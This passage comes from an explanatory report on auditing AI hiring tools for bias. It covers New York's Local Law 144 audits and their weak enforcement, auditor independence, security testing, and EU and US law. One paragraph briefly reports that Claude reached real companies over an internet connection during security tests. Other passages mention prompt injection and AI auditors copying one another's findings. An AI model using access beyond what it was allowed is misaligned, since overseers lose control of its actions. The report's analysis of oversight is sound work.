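When a tool gives a score instead of a recommendation, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, which can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The auditor reports a ratio of 1.0 between the women's share and the men's. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, who are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend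 measuring the gap at every possible cut-off.

The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific job, so it would not apply to the AI list at the Danish portal Jobindex, which suggests people for recruiters to contact. It does not require auditors to check for bias by age or disability.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. No public register of audits existed, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

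The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though by one industry estimate more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The public therefore has little information about hiring tools at most large employers. These figures don't show how many companies broke the law, because some of the software doesn't score applicants and some companies may not use scoring tools for jobs in New York.

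About 75% of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the rest. DCWP's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores don't measure how the tool scores applicants, and they will usually look fair because they don't depend on an applicant's group.

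An audit that uses historical data can also miss a disparity at one employer, because the auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose one employer contributes 1% of the records and selects 50% of men but 25% of women, while all the others select 50% of both. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is then 0.995 in the combined data, although it is 0.5 at this employer.

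A reader often can't tell whether this has happened. Gerchick and colleagues found matching figures in reports posted by different employers, and think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington likely published some results from the same analyses. One auditor, DCI Consulting Group, produced all these reports. The law may well permit the overlap, but a JetBlue applicant would not know how many of the people in the company's audit had applied to JetBlue.

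Basic details were often missing too. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires, and in 62% they could not find the type of job. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible under the law's definition. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when looking for the highest rate.

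### Applicants with no recorded race or sex

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. An auditor has to report the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios. Leaving them out can turn a failing result into a passing one.

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men who stated their sex. The published ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. Another 50 women and 50 men left the question blank, and the tool selected 10 of those women and 25 of those men. Among all applicants, it selected 55 of 150 women (36.7%) and 75 of 150 men (50%), so the true ratio is 0.73.

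The auditor can't calculate 0.73 without knowing who the missing people are, but can work out how wrong 0.9 might be. If a tool selected s of the n people known to be in a group, and x people are unrecorded, then

$$\frac{s}{n+x}\;\le\;\text{the group's selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unrecorded people belong to the group and the tool rejected every one, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. For the women in the example, the limits are 22.5% and 72.5%. Dividing these by the men's rate of 50% gives a ratio between 0.45 and 1.45.

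When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They chose this method to demonstrate the problem and accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

Auditors could easily narrow the range, because they usually know whom the tool selected even when they don't know the person's sex. In the example, the tool selected 35 of the 100 people whose sex was unrecorded and rejected 65. If the men's selection rate stays at 50%, the women's ratio is lowest when all 65 rejected people are women (0.55) and highest when all 35 selected people are women (1.19). The law doesn't require auditors to report how the unrecorded applicants fared, and Gerchick and colleagues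 recommend that future laws do. DCWP also forbids auditors to guess race or sex from other information, which avoids the errors such guesses introduce but means the data stays missing.

An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and this exclusion frequently removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

### Low ratios and claims of a pass

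Just over half of the audits (53%) reported at least one ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. Results seemed much better in an earlier, smaller collection, where Wright and colleagues found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8.

The two findings are more consistent than they seem, because each audit reports many ratios. If 4% of ratios are low and they vary independently, an audit with 20 ratios has a 56% chance of including at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96²⁰). Some low ratios will be due to chance, particularly in small groups, and DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance. So we can't tell from either figure how many of the tools are biased.

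Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew firm conclusions. One audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green for "clear". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't state how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor said tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

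### Employers that published nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job applicant might. The students checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 60% of the weight and the interview 40% is therefore covered, but another using identical software with those weights reversed is not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't check how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

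Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or uses no such tool. The researchers could count the employers that complied, but couldn't tell how many others were breaking the law.

An employer also has a reason not to publish a bad result. One violation lasting a whole year would cost at most $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost much more. If employers with low ratios tend not to publish them, the published ratios will look better than the typical tool's. Wright and colleagues suggest this may be why so few of the ratios they collected were low, but they could not see the unpublished ones.

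### How well the city checked the audits

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

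Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these 17 problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. They remain potential problems because nobody has fully investigated them. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review does not cover employers that had not.

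DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and this worked badly. Applicants seldom know whether a tool has scored them or whether the law covers it. Complaints may also fail to reach DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of DCWP, had given the city council part of the explanation six months earlier. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and had received few complaints. Given the hotline results, the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

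### What the city has changed since

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, check that employers repeat their audits each year, and sometimes ask for a demonstration of a tool. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, to research why complaints were so rare, or to commit to a full investigation of the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, who report these details, work for DCI, the auditor whose reports contained the matching figures. DCI sells audits under this law, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

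The agency has changed more than the law. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, reports that DCWP now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's approach to AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

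NYC Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill the NYC Council (2026) received in May would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP, with its own complaints portal, though its focus is consumer protection. Neither measure changes what a bias audit must contain. DCWP's official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, gives its effective date as July 2023.

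Repeating the Comptroller's exercise would be the best way to find out whether enforcement has improved. DCWP and an outside reviewer would examine the same new set of audits, and the number of problems that only the outside reviewer found would show how much the agency still misses.

### What is the case for audits?

The law has produced information that did not exist before. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise the audits only because employers had to publish them. More than half of those audits included a ratio below 0.8, which a company would be unlikely to have published by choice. The law also created work for auditors, who are still developing their methods.

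Audits can achieve more when someone is willing to act on the results. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model after testing it on real applications, and the Home Office announced a replacement for its police software when it published the National Physical Laboratory's tests. Both sets of tests measured the error rates of the system itself, and both organisations had reason to care about the results.

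A publication rule might also deter employers from using a badly biased tool. This is plausible but hard to measure in New York, because outsiders can't tell an employer that abandons a tool from one that hides its audit.

The main argument against audits is that they can give false reassurance. An applicant who reads that a tool has "passed" may not challenge a rejection, and an employer may stop looking for problems. A weak audit could then be worse than none. But a better rule could change the missing data, the pooling and the unrealistic cut-off. It would be harder to stop employers from deciding whether the law applies to them, since that depends on how their staff use a score.

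### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under New York's law, an auditor is not independent if they work for the employer or vendor, helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But the employer still chooses the auditor and normally pays the fee. A vendor may also commission an audit of its own tool. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, and auditors don't need its approval.

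This arrangement gives auditors a reason to please their clients, because a client who dislikes the result can hire somebody else next year. It also lets a company commission several audits and publish only the most favourable. Suppose a system has a serious fault, and each of three auditors independently has a 40% chance of missing it. At least one report will be clean 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), but all three will be clean only 6% of the time (0.4³). Requiring companies to register each audit before it begins, and to publish it whatever the result, could therefore make serious faults much harder to hide, even if auditors get no better at finding them.

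Selective reporting can happen within a single audit too. An employer whose impact ratio was 0.76, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.77 in successive quarters could ask for an audit of only the third quarter. DCWP lets employers limit the period as long as the summary includes the source of the data, and it asks auditors to explain any limit. Gerchick and colleagues describe a broader version in which someone tries different data or models until the figures look fair. Other researchers call this discrimination-hacking.

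Independence is a matter of degree, and each arrangement has its own weakness.

| Who examines the system | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI's tests of its GPT-4o update | Nobody outside can tell what the tests left out |
| An auditor whom the client chooses | Audits under Local Law 144 | The auditor may lose the client |
| A public body | The National Physical Laboratory's tests of police software | It needs money, expertise and legal powers |
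| Researchers or journalists | The pymetrics and Amsterdam studies | They usually need the organisation's permission |

Independent auditors aren't always competent. DCWP had no financial stake in the 32 companies and still found only one problem. A developer's own staff know the system best and are often the first to notice that something is wrong, as some of OpenAI's testers did. It makes sense for the developer to test widely and for an outsider to check a sample of those tests and add some of their own.

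The companies that build the most capable models are harder to audit than a hiring tool. An auditor who only put questions to Claude would never have found the internet connection that let it reach real companies during security tests. Finding it would have required inspecting the network, the contractor's work and the procedure for watching the logs. An audit of such a company therefore has to cover how the company operates as well as what its models do. That means giving outsiders sensitive access, which makes the auditor's own computers a target for anyone who wants to steal a model.

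### How security testers do it

Companies have long invited outsiders to attack their systems. In a penetration test, the company and the testers first agree in writing which systems are in scope, which methods are allowed and when the test will happen. The testers then try to break in. Their report lists each flaw with the steps needed to reproduce it, the company fixes the flaws, and the testers try again.

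Other researchers find flaws without a contract. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it, often 45 or 90 days, before publishing the details. The delay protects users from attackers who would exploit an early announcement, and the deadline stops the company from ignoring the report indefinitely. A coordinating centre such as CERT/CC can help when many companies use the same faulty software. Some companies also pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for each valid report.

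A bounty reverses the auditor's usual incentive, because the tester earns money by finding a fault. Gerchick and colleagues mention similar rewards for finding bias as an idea for future laws. A researcher would need many of the system's decisions to prove bias, whereas a single successful attack can prove a security flaw. The researcher and the company would also have to agree on which measure of bias counts.

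Outsiders could solve part of this problem by sending pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name. But these tests miss many proxies, and an employer may treat them as a breach of its terms of use. A bias bounty would work better if the company let researchers query a copy of the tool and see anonymised records of its real decisions.

AI systems also take longer to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix an unsafe database query in an afternoon, while a biased model may need new data and months of testing. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a company that receives a report of a new attack may have to remove some of the model's permissions.

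Security testing has limits that also apply to bias audits. Testers examine only what the contract covers, and only for a few weeks. A clean report means that they did not get in with the time and access they had. The report doesn't cover the next version of the software, and New York's yearly audits have the same weakness if a vendor updates its model a month after the auditor leaves. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that each audit state the tool's version number, which would at least let readers see when an audit is out of date.

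### AI systems as auditors

An AI model can read code, write test applications and attack another system far more cheaply than a person can, so it could repeat an audit after every update instead of once a year. OpenAI already uses one model to attack its browsing assistant. A successful attack is convincing evidence because anyone can replay it to check it.

An AI auditor's opinion is weaker evidence. For example, the AI reviewer in Kahn and Hastings' study listed the maximum of five flaws for every script. An organisation can measure an AI auditor's reliability by having it audit some systems with known faults and some that there is good reason to think are sound, then counting its mistakes on each group.

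Using several AI auditors helps only if they work separately. Suppose each has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a particular fault. Three auditors that work independently will all report it by mistake about once in 1,000 audits. If the second and third read the first one's report and repeat it, all three will be wrong about once in 10 audits. A reader who sees three matching reports can't tell whether the auditors worked independently or copied the first.

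The same copying can hide real faults. If the first auditor checks only selection rates, and the others concentrate on confirming its findings, nobody looks at the database queries. Giving each AI auditor separate instructions and having it submit its findings before seeing anyone else's reduces the problem. Auditors built on the same model may still share blind spots, just as models from different companies tend to write the same insecure code. It is also safer to require that every complaint include a failed test, a set of records or a working attack that a person can check.

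## What does the law require, and who enforces it?

As of December 2026, few laws require companies to check their AI systems for bias. The most demanding one, the EU's, is not yet fully in effect because the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI until December 2027. However, manufacturers there must already report security flaws that attackers are exploiting. In the United States, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the law on adverse impact, but applicants can still sue, and several states have their own rules.

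### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits or policing. Others are part of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A vendor of hiring software is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer.

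The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires a provider's training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The provider must examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also examine its assumptions about what the data measure. That duty is relevant to the US health-care algorithm, whose developer had assumed that spending measured illness.

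The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and has nothing like the four-fifths rule. Each provider chooses how to measure bias, so two providers could both comply while using conflicting measures.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security, and the provider must state the system's accuracy figures in the instructions. Where appropriate, the provider must guard against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make the model fail, which presumably include prompt injections. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible.

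The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets human reviewers understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Awareness may not achieve much, since a warning made no measurable difference to the Italian and German professionals who used a biased AI. Awareness is also hard to enforce, a problem that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

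The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which the advisers in the Polish job centres lacked. The deployer must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is short for detecting bias. In the earlier monitoring example, six months of logs would contain only 60 of the roughly 155 applicants needed from the smaller group.

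Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, under a written plan. The original Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, required the Commission to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026. Lawmakers have since dropped that requirement, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

### Who checks compliance in the EU

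Most providers assess their own compliance. Article 43, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside body, for every listed use except biometrics. A vendor of hiring software can therefore declare that its own product complies. Makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, sometimes need an outside assessment.

National authorities supervise most systems after that. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group made both. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would generally supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a German company's tool based on the same model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system and appoint independent auditors. A large company that breaks the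 rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The delay to December 2027

These duties were set to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a week before that date. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

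The official reason is that companies lacked technical standards explaining how to comply, and many countries had not set up their authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

Older systems get a longer exemption. If a vendor first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, neither the vendor nor its customers have to meet the high-risk rules unless the design later changes significantly. The vendor can keep selling new copies. The exemption could discourage repairs, because a vendor that significantly redesigns a biased system would lose it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

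### Using sensitive data to find bias

European data protection law tightly restricts the use of information about ethnicity, religion or health, so an employer may lack the data to calculate selection rates by ethnic group. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The Digital Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems and models. The new rule already applies, so a company can start checking for bias before the high-risk duties begin.

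The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the records, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked for tight limits in January 2026. Lawmakers kept the strict necessity test.

These conditions protect applicants but make monitoring and outside audits harder. Monitoring requires group data for as long as a system is in use, while the rule is designed for finding a bias, fixing it and then deleting the data. The ban on access by other parties may also keep the records from an outside auditor. The permission explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias for anyone except providers of high-risk systems.

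### Reporting security flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, whether or not they contain AI. Since September 11, 2026, their manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

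The reports go to national security response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Jones Day (2026), the duty also covers products that were already on sale. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but doesn't require the manufacturer to search its old products for flaws. The time limit for reporting starts when the company finds out, and a customer's complaint can count as notice.

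Most of the Act's other duties apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely and deal with vulnerabilities throughout the support period. Because these rules cover the finished product, an unsafe database query counts the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. A high-risk AI system that meets these rules will also satisfy the AI Act's security requirements where the two laws overlap.

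### Adverse impact in US law

US federal law has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Its main rule on biased hiring dates from 1971, when the Supreme Court held that an employer can break civil rights law by using a test that disproportionately excludes one group, even if nobody intended it. Congress wrote the principle into statute in 1991.

A case has three steps. The applicant first shows that a particular practice causes a substantial gap, for example that far fewer Black applicants pass a set of computer games. The employer can then defend the games by proving that they are job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer proves this, the applicant can still win by identifying another method that would serve the employer as well with a smaller gap, if the employer refuses to adopt it. The pymetrics records contain evidence only on the first step.

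In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact liability the lowest priority. According to the order, this liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race, undermining equal treatment. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that rested only on adverse impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. It later went further, issuing an opinion against the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

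An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring these cases themselves. But an applicant rarely knows how the software scored anyone else. The EEOC could demand an employer's records during an investigation, and without its help many applicants will struggle to get past the first step of a case.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading private case is against a vendor rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected each time. He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

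Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the adverse-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. US discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged that the software itself rejected some applicants and advanced others. A spreadsheet vendor would not be an agent just because an employer used its product to sort applicants, since the spreadsheet only applies the employer's own rule. Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

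In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country who were 40 or older and had been rejected through Workday since September 2020. The group could be enormous. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. The decision was preliminary, and Workday could later ask the court to break up the group. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over adverse impact, and the claim would fail if that view prevailed.

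The two rulings establish only that a vendor can face a discrimination lawsuit if its software does the employer's job of screening people. Neither found that Workday's software discriminates, and other courts needn't agree. The principle could still matter a great deal for detecting bias, because a vendor can combine results from many similar jobs, while a single employer may have too few applicants for a useful test.

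### Illinois and California

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for such a group, and they must tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions. The state's Department of Human Rights handles complaints, and people can take a case to court. The law doesn't require employers to test their AI, although they can hardly know whether they comply without testing it.

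One of California's two sets of rules, its civil rights regulations, has applied to automated hiring systems since October 1, 2025. The regulations require employers to keep related records for four years. Testing for bias is optional, but an employer that skips it has a weaker defence in a discrimination case, where it is relevant whether the employer tested, how well it did so and how it responded to the results.

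The other set comes from the state's privacy agency. From January 1, 2027, businesses that replace human judgement with automated technology in important decisions, including hiring and lending, must notify people beforehand and explain the decision on request. They must also let people opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a person or another exception applies. The rules also require some businesses to have yearly cybersecurity audits. The first reports are due in April 2028 from businesses with revenue above $100 million.

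### Colorado's retreat

In 2024, Colorado passed a much stricter law that would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general had agreed not to enforce it that summer. A federal executive order against state AI laws also put pressure on the state.

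On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). xAI's lawsuit could still delay the effective date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), published in May.

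The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises new duties for developers and deployers of technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters. Developers must document a system's intended uses, training data and known limits. Deployers must tell people that they are using the system and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. The person can then correct wrong personal data and request "meaningful human review". Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

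The attorney general enforces the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible, before suing. Individuals can't sue under this law, but it sets out how courts should divide the blame between developer and deployer in cases under existing discrimination law. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that the law voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology.

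Human review on request will help someone whose file contains an obvious mistake. It is unlikely to reveal bias, because the law doesn't require the company to compare groups.

### Should checks be compulsory?

People who favour compulsory checks argue that companies won't look for faults they don't have to report. A company that tests its system and finds a racial gap has created evidence that an applicant could use in court, so it may prefer not to test. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that Colorado's new law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems and gives individuals no right to sue.

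The evidence partly supports them. Many US hospitals don't check most of their predictive models for bias. But Amsterdam tested its welfare model far more thoroughly than New York's Local Law 144 requires of employers, and pymetrics tested every model before release. The threat of a lawsuit can also motivate a company to test, so the federal retreat matters more than it would if other laws required testing.

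Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that critics of the 2024 Colorado law said it would be expensive and that technology companies would avoid the state. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus mostly bought time. The rules can also make opposing demands. California requires employers to keep hiring records for four years, while the EU requires companies to delete sensitive data once they have corrected a bias. An international employer could satisfy both by keeping separate files, but that costs money. Cost is a stronger objection when the required check is poor, as many of New York's audits were.

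The most serious legal objection is that making results equal can itself be discrimination. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. Under the ruling, an employer can throw out test results for such a reason only if it has strong evidence that it would lose an adverse-impact case by keeping them.

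This rules out some of the repairs described earlier. A US employer can't give one racial group a lower cut-off. Reweighting the training data by race is risky because courts have not settled whether it counts as treating applicants differently. An employer is much safer dropping a game that doesn't predict job performance, or training the model on a better measure of good work, because the same test then applies to everyone.

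The objection is therefore stronger against a duty to equalise results than against a duty to measure them. Critics can fairly reply that an employer who must publish a low ratio will feel pressure to raise it by whatever means it can. Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by stating which repairs are legal, so companies that find a gap have a safe way to respond.

### Which checks each law demands

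| Law | Human review | Monitoring | Retraining or other repair | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Required | Required | Must reduce bias, by any suitable method | Mostly self-assessment |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (in full from December 2027) | Left to choice | Must track vulnerabilities and report exploited ones | Must deal with flaws during the support period | Mostly self-assessment |
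| US federal employment law | Left to choice | Left to choice | No set method, but an unjustified gap can be illegal | Left to choice |
| Illinois | Left to choice | Left to choice | No set method, but a discriminatory effect is illegal | Left to choice |
| California civil rights rules | Left to choice | Left to choice | No set method, but discrimination is illegal | Left to choice, though testing can help in court |
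| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | One way to avoid offering an opt-out | Left to choice | Left to choice | Security only, for some businesses from 2028 |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | On request, after an unfavourable decision | Left to choice | Must correct wrong personal data | Left to choice |

Of these laws, only New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of hiring software. None requires retraining, which is sensible because retraining isn't always the right fix. Most of the US rules also let employers decide whether to monitor the software. That choice matters most, because bias rarely shows in a single decision.
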